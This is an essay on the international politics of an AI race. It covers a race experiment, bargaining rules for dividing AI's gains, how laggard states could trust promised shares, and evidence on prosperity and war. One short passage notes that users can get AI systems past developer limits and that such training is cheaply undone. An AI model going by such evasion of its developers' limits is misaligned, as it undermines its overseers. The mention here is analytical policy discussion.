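These results depend on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy anyway. Tan intends the model for a race already under way, and contrasts it with Abraham and colleagues' model, in which countries choose whether to start one. If one state's restraint could persuade the other to wait, the disaster would no longer cancel out. Restraint, whether motivated by gains or by danger, is therefore more likely to work if states agree on it early.

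### An experiment with a simplified race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. The main analysis included 338 people. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

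The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had made Unsafe choices could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Two players who always chose Safe in a nine-round game would earn 59 units each. If both always chose Unsafe and the maximum risk was 90 per cent, each could expect about 7. But a player facing an opponent who always chose Safe could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once, with only a 10 per cent risk of losing it. The expected value of doing so was about 99 units. The experiment therefore tested a race in which a player with a tiny lead takes everything, the kind that Drexler hopes abundance would make less attractive. It did not test whether people race less when the loser also becomes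 rich, or when a disaster would harm both sides.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but in both groups players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but found no such relationship. In the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which they added later, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, significantly more than in the other two groups.

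When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players tended to match their opponent's previous choice. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. People would behave this way in an assurance game, although the analysis cannot show that one player's choice caused the other's.

The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe choices is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant when the analysis included players' first choices, and not significant when it didn't. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again.

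## How the gains would be divided

If two states agree not to race, they still have to settle who gets what. Almost any division of a thousandfold increase would leave both richer than today, so they could agree that neither should lose and still dispute which division to choose. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler said that what matters is "some reasonable division of gains". His 2024 essay of the same name adds that a great expansion reduces "concerns over competing notions of fairness". He does not say which division would be reasonable. The calculations here assume that both sides keep any bargain they make.

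### Baselines

Drexler measures gains against what each side holds today. They could also be measured against what each side could expect from a race. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) compares compromise with a winner-takes-all fight and argues that groups with different values may expect to do better by compromising. A third baseline is a moral minimum, enough for everyone to live decently whatever they own now or could win.

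When great growth is expected, a state that leads in AI has reason to prefer the race baseline, which measures gains from what each side would expect to get if the race continued, because an equal division then looks like a large gift to its rival. The state that is behind can object that this baseline rewards the leader for being dangerous. It will prefer to measure from what each side has today, or from a moral minimum if its people are poor.

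Even parties that both want equality can disagree about the baseline. *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of two people sharing $30 when one of them already has $10. They could take $15 each, or the one with $10 could take only $10 more, so that both end up with $20.

### Four rules

The simplest rule is an equal split, but an equal split between states can be unequal per person. If the United States and China each took half, there would be about four times as much per American as per Chinese citizen.

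A proportional rule keeps everyone's present share of the total. Drexler comes close to this in the talk when he suggests that AI could end poverty "while preserving relative wealth".

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule under which two parties choose the deal that gives the largest product of their gains in utility, measured against having no agreement. For example, they would choose gains of 2 and 4, with a product of 8, over gains of 1 and 6, with a product of 6, even though the second pair adds up to more. Nash derived the rule from a few conditions. No other available deal may be better for both parties, parties in identical positions must gain equally, and removing options they would not have chosen must not change the result. He assumed that the parties were rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully aware of each other's preferences.

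The fourth rule guarantees each side a floor and leaves the rest to peaceful competition.

Suppose A starts with 0.8 units and B with 0.2, and both have logarithmic utility. Under the fourth rule, suppose also that each side is guaranteed a tenth of the new total and that A wins 80 per cent of the rest, matching its present share. The next table shows each side's gains relative to today's holdings.

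| Rule | A's share, 50% growth | Gains of A and B | A's share, thousandfold growth | Gains of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | −0.06 and 1.32 | 50% | 6.44 and 7.82 |
| Proportional | 80% | 0.41 and 0.41 | 80% | 6.91 and 6.91 |
| Nash | 72% | 0.30 and 0.75 | 54% | 6.52 and 7.73 |
| Floor, then competition | 74% | 0.33 and 0.67 | 74% | 6.83 and 7.17 |

After 50 per cent growth, A would reject an equal split because it would leave A with 0.75 units, less than the 0.8 it started with. Nash's rule would give A 72 per cent of the total. After thousandfold growth, both sides' starting holdings are tiny compared with the total, so their positions are nearly alike and Nash's rule would give A only about 54 per cent. The proportional rule would give A 80 per cent in both cases.

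A therefore likes the proportional rule best and B likes it least. But with thousandfold growth, even an equal split would make A 625 times richer than today. Moving from the proportional rule to an equal split reduces A's gain by 0.47 however much the total grows. That is more than A's whole gain under the proportional rule when the total grows by half, but only about 7 per cent of it when the total grows a thousandfold. This supports Drexler's point about competing notions of fairness.

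Suppose A can either accept the Nash division or insist on the proportional one, and that both sides lose the growth if the talks collapse. With 50 per cent growth, A should insist if it is more than 73 per cent sure that B will give in. With thousandfold growth, it has to be 94 per cent sure. If A offers the proportional division, B has to be 54 per cent sure that A will give in before insisting on the Nash division in the first case, and 89 per cent sure in the second. Abundance therefore makes insisting riskier for both sides, but each can see that the other has a great deal to lose and may expect it to give in.

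The floor is harder to judge because nobody knows who will win the competition. If B won none of the rest, it would have only a tenth of the total. That would make B poorer than today after 50 per cent growth, but five hundred times richer after thousandfold growth. The competition might also happen only once. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* repeats the warning that the first country to claim resources in space could stay ahead permanently. A floor would then keep the other countries comfortable without letting them catch up.

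### What happens without a deal

Nash measured each side's gains against what it would get if the two sides failed to cooperate. In an AI race, that may be very different from what it has today. Suppose that without a deal A and B would race, and A would have an 80 per cent chance of winning. The race would destroy 30 per cent of the total, and the winner would get nine-tenths of what was left. A would value this gamble as highly as a certain 41 per cent of the total, and B would value it as highly as a certain 11 per cent.

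| Baseline for Nash's rule | A's share, 50% growth | A's share, thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Today's holdings | 72% | 54% |
| Expected result of the race | 68% | 68% |
| The same moral minimum for both | 50% | 50% |

With the race as the baseline, A gets 68 per cent of the total however large it becomes, because what each side expects from the race grows with the total. Abundance leads to a more equal bargain only if both sides would lose the growth by failing to agree. If they have the same moral minimum, Nash's rule treats their positions as identical and divides the total equally, though after 50 per cent growth A would do better to keep what it has than to accept half.

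After thousandfold growth, A does best with the race baseline and B with the moral minimum. But the minimum would bring B very little if it were only guaranteed, and not used as the baseline for a bargain. If it were set at 0.3 units, B would need a fifth of the total to reach it after 50 per cent growth, but only three ten-thousandths after thousandfold growth, so A could meet the guarantee and keep nearly everything.

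Power can also affect how the two sides divide the gains above the baseline. Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, imagine two siblings dividing an inheritance of ten euros. If they went to court, they would waste seven euros, and the one with the better lawyer would get two of the remaining three. Under Nash's rule, they split the seven euros they save by not fighting equally, leaving them with 5.50 and 4.50. Esteban and Sákovics argue that the stronger sibling would also have the advantage in a dispute over those seven euros, and in any later dispute over what was still undivided. The siblings foresee this and agree on about 6.67 and 3.33. By the same reasoning, if A were four times as strong as B at every stage, A would get 80 per cent of any total.

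In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) points out that some people would be satisfied with less today than once they are very rich, which is a reason to agree on a division before the growth happens.

### Threats

If the baseline determines how the gains are divided, each side can gain by making the other's baseline worse. Nash's first paper on bargaining left this out, but *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended his theory to cases where threats matter.

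Suppose A threatens that, if the talks fail, it will impose a blockade that halves B's present holdings. With today's holdings as the baseline, the threat raises A's share under Nash's rule from 72 to 77 per cent after 50 per cent growth, but only from 54 to 56 per cent after thousandfold growth. Abundance makes the threat less effective because B's present holdings matter less, but those two percentage points are still worth more than eighteen times everything the two sides own today. If A can instead threaten to halve what B would expect from a race, A's share rises from 68 to 73 per cent at any level of growth.

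Racing, like making a threat, can win a side a larger share of the gains. If A raised its chance of winning from 80 to 90 per cent before the talks, its share would rise from 68 to 74 per cent. So an agreement to divide the gains according to who was ahead would give both sides a reason to race until they signed it.

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) models this problem with two countries that arm before they negotiate. It compares Nash's rule with two others: splitting equally what the countries gain by avoiding war, and equal sacrifice, under which each side gives up the same amount relative to the best deal it could hope for. The countries arm more when the division depends more on what each could expect from war. Nash's rule always leads to some arming, and splitting the gains equally usually leads to more. Equal sacrifice leads to the least, and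 to none if trade is so valuable that each country would rather have half of the disputed resource and trade than own all of it without trade.

Under all three rules, the countries arm less than if they expected war, and neither gains by starting one. But the model covers a single period, and Garfinkel and Syropoulos warn that war may become attractive if the winner would never have to arm again. A decisive advantage in AI might put the winner in that position.

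A threat can also do harm if someone carries it out. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that threats to destroy things others value could wipe out much of the gains from compromise, and that preventing them would be worth considerable sacrifice.

### Fairness as a bargaining tool

Climate negotiations suggest that states will choose the idea of fairness that suits them. In 2004 Lange and colleagues asked 230 people involved in climate policy how strongly various parties would support different rules for sharing the right to emit greenhouse gases. One rule gave every person an equal right, and another gave each country rights in proportion to its present emissions. Lange and colleagues had also estimated what each rule would cost.

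Equal emission rights per person would be the cheapest rule for developing countries and the most expensive for the European Union, Russia and the United States. About 60 per cent of respondents expected developing countries to support it strongly, and 36 per cent expected the United States to. For the rule based on present emissions, the figures were 29 per cent for developing countries and 61 per cent for the United States. Expected support did not always match self-interest, as few respondents expected the United States to support the rule that Lange and colleagues estimated would cost it least. The survey also measured only respondents' perceptions of the parties' positions.

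AI negotiations could go the same way, with the leader arguing for present shares and a poorer, more populous rival arguing for equal shares per person. Even so, Lange and colleagues think that a party with no fairness argument on its side has less bargaining power.

### People outside the bargain

Nash's rule covers only the parties who must agree to the deal. A country with no leading AI company and no way to obstruct the others could be left out, even if it supplied minerals or data. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that in a country behind the technological frontier, part of the income from capital and AI may go abroad. Inequality within the country might then fall, but only because its people had less income overall.

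*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that hosting an AI company does not give a country the only legitimate claim to the company's profits. Workers, users, people whose writing trained the models, and communities near mines and power stations may also have claims, and they are often in other countries. Treaties, royalties or an international fund could direct money to them, but the host countries would have to agree.

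Money cannot repair every harm, either. Someone might lose a way of life to automation, or a child in an accident caused by a rushed AI system. Drexler sets such disruptions aside, and the difficulty doesn't show up in the logarithmic model, where a large enough payment can make up for any fixed loss. But if the value of wealth levels off as people's wants are met, some losses are too great for any payment to make up for.

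### Moral claims to a share

Bargaining theory describes what parties can get, which may differ from what they are owed. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They begin with the Chamberlens, a London family of barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. By contrast, when the engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, Volvo let other carmakers use it without paying.

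Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments:

- **Human rights.** People have a right to essentials such as food and health care, and technology is often the best practical way to provide them. This argument supports only a minimum, because the claim ends once those needs are met.
- **Beneficence.** People should do something extremely good if it costs them little. AI is expensive to build, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the cost is small compared with what wide sharing could achieve.
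- **Circumstances of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country. If such unchosen differences are unfair, people with access to powerful technology should help to reduce them.
- **Shared knowledge.** AI developers build on centuries of mathematics and on public research, data and infrastructure. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who passively benefit from public goods usually owe nothing in return, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies actively use this knowledge on an industrial scale to make money.
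- **Global institutions.** Trade and property rules bind everyone, and some of them help to keep people poor. Those who benefit from the system share a duty to correct it.

These arguments support different divisions. The human rights argument justifies a minimum share for everyone, while the argument from circumstances of birth points towards equality between people. The argument from shared knowledge supports a return for everyone who contributed, with larger returns for those who contributed more. None clearly supports dividing the gains in proportion to present wealth.

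Inventors and investors can argue that they deserve the gains because they did the work and took the risk. Investors put in their money before they know whether a project will succeed, and many lose it. If everyone shares the profits but only investors bear the losses, fewer people will invest. The article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science also protects the interests of authors.

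Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors and investors should receive a fair return, and that some people may be owed more than others. They reject only an exclusive claim to the benefits. They think it is hard to explain how one party's invention could oblige everyone else to go without, especially when many others helped make it possible. But they do not say how large anyone's share should be, so whoever leads in AI could accept their claim and still offer others very little.

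One proposal is a "Windfall Trust" for all living people, which would receive a percentage of the returns from advanced AI. That percentage could be low enough to keep investors interested and still be worth a great deal. If the total to be divided grew a thousandfold, 1 per cent of it would be ten times today's entire total.

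## Whether those who fall behind can trust a promised share

A promised share of AI's gains is worth little to a state that doubts it will be paid. Suppose state A leads the race to build advanced AI and promises state B a tenth of total wealth, which will grow a thousandfold. B would be paid only after the growth, when A may have a decisive advantage and B may have no way to collect. B can rely on the promise only if B will still be able to punish A for breaking it, or if A gives B something early that A cannot take back.

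Abundance can make the promise easier to keep. With a relative risk aversion of 1.4, the value to A of keeping B's tenth for itself falls from 0.07 after 50 per cent growth to 0.005 after thousandfold growth, so even a slight concern for its reputation might lead A to hand it over. But B may worry less about A withholding the share than about A wanting to conquer it or overthrow its government, and A might still want to do so after becoming richer.

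### Why the laggard doubts the promise

*The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a technology race in which the leader can try to buy off the laggard. Suppose the leader pays the laggard every year not to race. The leader has no reason to keep paying once the laggard can no longer catch up, so the laggard, foreseeing this, refuses the deal at the start. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

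Stafford and Trager find that a different bargain can work, even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research. The leader has a continuing reason to keep sharing because the laggard stays close enough to resume racing. But when winning would bring very large rewards, the gap between them must be neither too small nor too large. The leader has no need to bargain with a rival that is far behind, and a rival that is nearly level may prefer to try to win.

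*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. States often prove good faith by making a sacrifice that a hostile state would refuse to make. That fails here because a hostile United States would gain even more than a peaceful one from keeping its rivals calm until it could dominate them, so it would make the same sacrifice. Public promises are not much better. Voters may forgive a president who broke his word to an adversary and won, and other countries may have lost the means to retaliate. Even a sincere government cannot guarantee that its successors will keep its promises.

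Patell and Guest are more hopeful if the rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use it. The promise might also only need to last until the rival catches up.

In the earlier example of preventive war, B could expect 35 per cent of the total from fighting now and 7 per cent from fighting later. If A promises half, a risk-neutral B should wait only if it thinks A is at least 65 per cent likely to keep its word. If B has logarithmic utility, this threshold is 50 per cent for tenfold growth and 47 per cent for thousandfold growth, and it never falls below 44 per cent, however large the total. Abundance therefore lets B accept a less reliable promise, but B still needs some reason to believe that A will keep it.

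### What a leader could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things that states with advanced AI could share: the resources for developing AI, such as chips, data and training methods; access to finished systems, for instance through subsidies; and the money AI brings in, through foreign aid or a global fund that owns shares in AI companies. The paper focuses mainly on poorer countries, but it suggests that a dominant United States might also share benefits with its competitors, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive.

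Governments have a poor record of keeping such promises. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of the 31 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, exceeded that target. Dennis and colleagues warn that a broken promise can leave a country more vulnerable, because it has made plans that depend on the help. A country that runs its public services on foreign AI also gives the supplier a way to coerce it. The leader in AI could restrict technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offer it back as a concession.

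Justen distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power in *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024). Online access to an AI model is a benefit that the supplier can withdraw at any moment. A copy of the model, or a veto over how the supplier uses it, gives the recipient power. Justen thinks a state may want power in return for giving up its own advanced AI programme.

The table compares the main devices for making a promise believable, where A is the leader and B the laggard.

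| Device | What B gets | When | Who can revoke it | If A pulls far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payments or model access | Income or AI services | As the gains arrive | A | A can stop |
| Early transfer of chips or know-how | Means to build its own AI | Before A is far ahead | Nobody, unless the chips have remote locks | B keeps them, but they become outdated |
| Shares in AI companies | A claim on future profits | Before the growth | The companies' home government | A can freeze or seize them |
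| Joint project | A vote and a share of results | From the start | The host country | The host may take over |
| A's chips held abroad | A way to punish A | Before the growth | The country holding them | Works until A can replace or recapture them |
| Control of a vital supply | A way to punish A | Already in place | The supplier | Works until A finds a substitute |
| Nuclear deterrent | The ability to retaliate | Already in place | B | Works unless AI defeats it |
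| Chip sales tied to safety standards | Chips | While B complies | The exporters | A can stop selling |
| AI bound by a treaty | Limits on A's AI | Before A is far ahead | Anyone able to retrain the AI | Works only if later systems keep the limits |

### Handing over a share early

B can keep using chips on its own territory even if A changes its mind. But chips become outdated, so a single delivery might protect B for only a few years. A may also want the chips to have built-in controls that prevent B from training dangerous systems. Dennis and colleagues discuss such controls as a safety measure, but if A could operate them alone, B would again depend on A's promise.

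Shares in AI companies would rise in value as AI made the companies richer. But B could lose them in a dispute, because the companies' home government can freeze foreign-owned property. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that other countries' access to AI should not depend too heavily on the United States or China.

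Once B has the formula for a medicine or the design of a cheap solar panel, B can keep using it without A's permission. If such information becomes as valuable as Drexler expects, A could deliver some of the abundance in a form it could not take back. That would make B healthier and richer, though not necessarily able to defend itself.

### Making a broken promise costly

A could also put something valuable within reach of others, who would take it if A broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This arrangement could continue indefinitely, whereas a deposit of money would need an end date, after which the United States could attack without losing anything.

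The deposit would have to be very large. After thousandfold growth, A has 900 units if it pays B's tenth and 1,000 if it does not, so the penalty for cheating must exceed 100 units. Everything A owns today is worth only half a unit, so the deposit has to grow with the economy, as chips abroad would if they kept producing a fixed share of A's output. That share would have to exceed a tenth, or a fifth if A were risk-neutral and there were only an even chance that the host would act. To guarantee B half the total, A would have to put more than half its output under the host's control.

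Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such arrangements today. A might also recapture the chips if it were powerful enough, though it would have to strike the host and its victim at once. They also suggest depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

Some countries already have leverage over the leader because they make things it needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and the United States needed the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to restrict China's access to chip technology. These countries could also withhold supplies from the United States if it broke a promise to them. China has less power over advanced chips, but it refines most of the world's rare earth metals. This protection would weaken if AI helped the leader make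 everything at home.

Nuclear weapons give B a way to enforce A's promise without A's cooperation. They would protect B if A were merely richer, but might fail if A's AI could defeat them. A could reassure B by leaving those weapons safe from attack. As Katzke and Futerman note, the United States and the Soviet Union took a step in this direction in 1990, when they agreed to give priority to weapons that could survive a first strike.

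The threat of sabotage is a weaker form of enforcement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that it stays stable only while rivals can see and disrupt one another's AI projects. Security would have to be tight enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI but loose enough for rival governments to get in.

### Joint projects and conditional trade

If several states built the most advanced AI together, none of them would have a private lead to abuse. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes creating such a project by treaty and distributing its benefits among its members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to give countries without advanced AI a legitimate way to obtain it. Some plans reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*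 (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would let only a joint laboratory use more than a set amount of computing to train a model.

But the host government could seize the laboratory and its chips. Members could guard against this by keeping working copies of the AI in several countries, though thieves would then have more places to steal it from.

Other proposals offer trade in return for safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which states would get advanced chips if they accepted oversight of their use. Other plans would limit trade with states that fail to meet agreed standards. These measures enforce the laggard's promises better than the leader's, because a chip exporter can cut off its customers, who may have nothing to withhold in return. The leader would be restrained only if it also needed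 something from the other members.

Most of these agreements need verification. Patell and Guest note that a rival would have to confirm that the AI systems it knows about cannot be used against it and that no others are hidden. A treaty without good inspections can make countries feel safer than they are. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons but secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

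### Letting AI enforce the bargain

AI might make promises more binding than human governments can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, describes hypothetical "treaty bots" that both sides could check and that would enforce their agreement. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI arbitrators that could examine evidence, decide who had broken a contract and release deposits automatically. It also says that current systems are not neutral enough for this, or secure enough for high-stakes negotiations.

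A could also train its own AI to refuse orders to attack other countries. Patell and Guest discuss adding respect for sovereignty to model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI to behave. They see several obstacles:

- Users can often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply undo this kind of training.
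- An AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.
- AI systems help to build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the limit on to the next.

A limit that lasted could also be dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI could keep enforcing an agreement even after both sides regretted it.

### Three historical tests

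In 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made a similar offer to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager report that about 40 countries could build such weapons but only nine have done so. They think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt not to, though American protection of allies also discouraged proliferation. The policy failed seriously in 1974, when India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The nuclear powers also promised in the treaty to pursue disarmament, but more than half a century later they all still have nuclear weapons.

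Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine sent the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, and the first deliveries of both were due within the same ten months. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia delivered the fuel, but it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, after Ukraine had handed over all the warheads and could no longer withhold them. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money after the invasion, but the memorandum had not obliged them to defend Ukraine.

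During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments and charities set up COVAX to share vaccines with poorer countries. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. Rich countries had reserved much of the early supply. COVAX also relied heavily on a manufacturer in India, whose government halted most exports when infections surged there. COVAX's contracts were of little use while the Indian government wanted the doses for its own country. Sharing became much easier in 2022, once vaccines were plentiful. This supports Drexler's view that people are more generous when they have more, but by then many people had died waiting for doses.

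In these cases, promises worked best when both sides carried them out in small steps, as when Ukraine exchanged warheads for fuel. Promises due after one side had given up its leverage did worse. Much of AI's abundance would also arrive late, so the side that fell behind would want to keep some leverage until it did.

### Whether sharing would arm the laggard

The chips and knowledge that reassure B could also help it build weapons or overtake A. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing could spread dangerous capabilities to people who would misuse them, and that having more developers at the frontier could increase the pressure to skip safety tests. Sharing technology may also bring a laggard close enough to the leader to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. In Stafford and Trager's model, A keeps its promise because B could resume racing, so A cannot remove that danger without also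 weakening B's assurance that the promise will be kept.

A could share income or AI services instead. It could let B's hospitals and factories use its models, refuse requests to design weapons, and end access if B cheated. This would give B much of the wealth with less of the military power. But B has most reason to doubt the benefits that A can easily cut off. Justen likewise writes that revocable benefits require more credibility.

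How far B can rely on services therefore depends on what else protects it. If B has a secure nuclear deterrent, it would lose income but not its independence if A broke its promise, and it could reduce the loss by asking for medicines, designs and some chips in advance. If AI could defeat that deterrent, income would not make up for the lost security. B would need to obtain its own AI, or reliable limits on A's, before A pulled ahead.

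## Whether prosperity has made wars between states rarer

Most countries are many times richer than they were two centuries ago, so if wealth makes rivals less willing to fight, the historical record should show it. Scholars have studied whether war is related to how rich a state is, how fast its economy grows, and whether it grows faster than its rivals. Drexler's argument is mainly about how rich states are, since he expects very rich ones to see little point in fighting over resources. But AI would also bring rapid growth, probably faster in some countries than in others, and the evidence on growth is less encouraging than the evidence on wealth.

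### What rich states fight over

For decades, researchers found no significant link between a country's income per person and whether it fought other countries. *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict* (Gartzke, 2023) cites four such studies published between 1960 and 1992. By contrast, many studies have found that civil wars are much more common in poor countries.

Erik Gartzke, a political scientist, thinks wealth has two opposite effects on war between states, which can mask each other in the data. A rich state can send forces further from home, but it gains less from conquering land, because its economy depends more on skills and capital than on soil and minerals, and soldiers to occupy the land are expensive. It would usually rather buy oil than steal it, though it may still use force to change another government's policies. Gartzke and Dominic Rohner model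 these two effects formally in *To conquer or compel*.

In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fought alone because it had seized Kuwait for its oil and cash reserves, and any ally would have wanted part of the spoils. The United States assembled a coalition of at least 33 other countries because they could all share the aim of restoring Kuwait's borders without any of them getting less.

Gartzke tested his account on three datasets covering wars and smaller clashes. More developed states suffered fewer battle deaths, and so did their opponents. He thinks this is because rich states seldom fight over territory, which tends to cause the deadliest conflicts.

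These findings support Drexler's claim about resources, with two reservations. Gartzke expects wars between rich states to be especially bloody when the policy at stake is fundamental, as it was in the world wars. Control of superintelligence could be such a case. His account also assumes that an occupier needs many well-paid soldiers, which may no longer be true if robots can do their work.

The effect of wealth on conflict may depend on how rich a state already is. *Violent Adolescence* (Boehmer and Sobek, 2005) examined all states from 1870 to 1992 and found that those at an intermediate level of development were the most likely to start or join militarised conflicts. The poorest states had the most to gain from new territory but were too weak to take it, and the richest had less use for it. If this pattern still holds, growth from AI could make some poor countries more dangerous to their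 neighbours at first, and less dangerous only as they became richer still.

Oil provides a more direct test of whether states fight over resources. In *The geography of interstate resource wars*, Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015) predicted that conflict would be more likely when one country's oil was near the border, where a neighbour could seize it more easily. They tested this using data on oilfields' distances from borders from 1946 to 2008. In *Asymmetric oil*, they report that, compared with neighbours that both lack oil, conflict is three to four times as likely when one country has oil near the border and the other has none.

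Cheap solar power from AI would make that oil less worth taking. But the result also suggests that wealth attracts attacks when an army can capture it. Gartzke quotes Malthus's observation that, among herding peoples, the Tartars had better land than the Arabs and so more cattle, which made their raids yield more plunder and their wars bloodier. Chip factories and data centres also have fixed locations, though an attacker might easily wreck them.

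### Why growth can raise the risk

Rapid growth seems to make states more willing to fight. In *Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict*, Boehmer (2010) studied a worldwide sample of states from 1875 to 1999 and found that economic growth raised the risk of violent conflict with other states, while growth in military spending did not. He found no evidence that economic slowdowns lead to war. He attributes the higher risk to leaders becoming more willing, after several years of growth, to answer a challenge with force and then to escalate.

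Boehmer and Sacko (2023), in *Economic Growth's Catalyzing Effect on War*, reached a similar result for wars, both for single states and for pairs of states. They blame the optimism that long expansions create among leaders and the public, and find that trade and democracy work against it. Such optimism is a problem for Drexler's argument, which depends on leaders doubting that they would win.

China is an obvious counterexample. Its economy has grown more than thirtyfold since 1978, but it has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. But one exception does not disprove a statistical pattern, and several of China's main rivals have nuclear weapons.

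Growth has no simple effect on war because it raises both the income people give up by fighting and the value of what the winner takes. *Economic shocks and civil war* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2009) applies this point to civil wars. The poor give up less income by fighting, which is often used to explain why poor countries have more civil wars, but they also have less for anyone to seize, so the two effects can cancel out. A sudden fall in income makes fighting more attractive because people give up less by fighting this year, while the land or power that the winner gains will still be valuable when the economy recovers.

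Suppose a group earns 100 units a year, and fighting would cost it half of this year's income. After allowing for the chance of defeat, the group expects to gain 40 units of future income by fighting. The table shows how growth and shocks change its choice.

| Situation | Cost of fighting now | Expected gain | Does fighting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | 50 | 40 | No |
| All incomes are permanently ten times higher | 500 | 400 | No |
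| This year's income falls by half | 25 | 40 | Yes |
| Incomes will soon rise a thousandfold | 50 | 40,000 | Yes |

The last row describes a race for AI. It follows from Chassang and Padró i Miquel's reasoning, though they don't include it. Because the growth is still to come, it raises the expected gain without raising the cost of fighting now. The expected gain would be far smaller if, as Drexler argues, fighting endangered the growth.

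In a model by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, each side has its own imperfect information about the economy. Mutual suspicion then makes a fall in income more dangerous, because each side may attack if it thinks the other has become desperate.

Tests of these ideas have produced conflicting results. Some researchers have found more civil wars when a country's export prices rise, perhaps because rebels have more wealth to fight over, but others have found that rising prices greatly reduce the risk of new conflicts. *Economic Shocks and Conflict* shows that these results depend on how researchers define conflict and which cases they include, and warns that journals may favour striking findings.

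Short-term economic conditions may also matter less for wars between states than for civil wars. *Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) finds that economic factors seem to play a role in the outbreak of civil wars. For wars between states, it uses historical accounts to identify cases where the motive was not a short-run economic one.

### Trade between rivals

Many statistical studies have found fewer militarised disputes between countries that trade more with each other. The usual explanation is that war would interrupt the trade, so both sides have something to lose, much as they would in Drexler's model.

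*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes several objections. If trade makes one state reluctant to fight, its rival may push harder, so the overall effect on war is unclear. Peace may also depend less on the amount of trade than on government policy and on whether powerful groups at home want trade to continue. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade restrains a state only while it expects the trade to last. A state that expects to be cut off may fight while it still has supplies.

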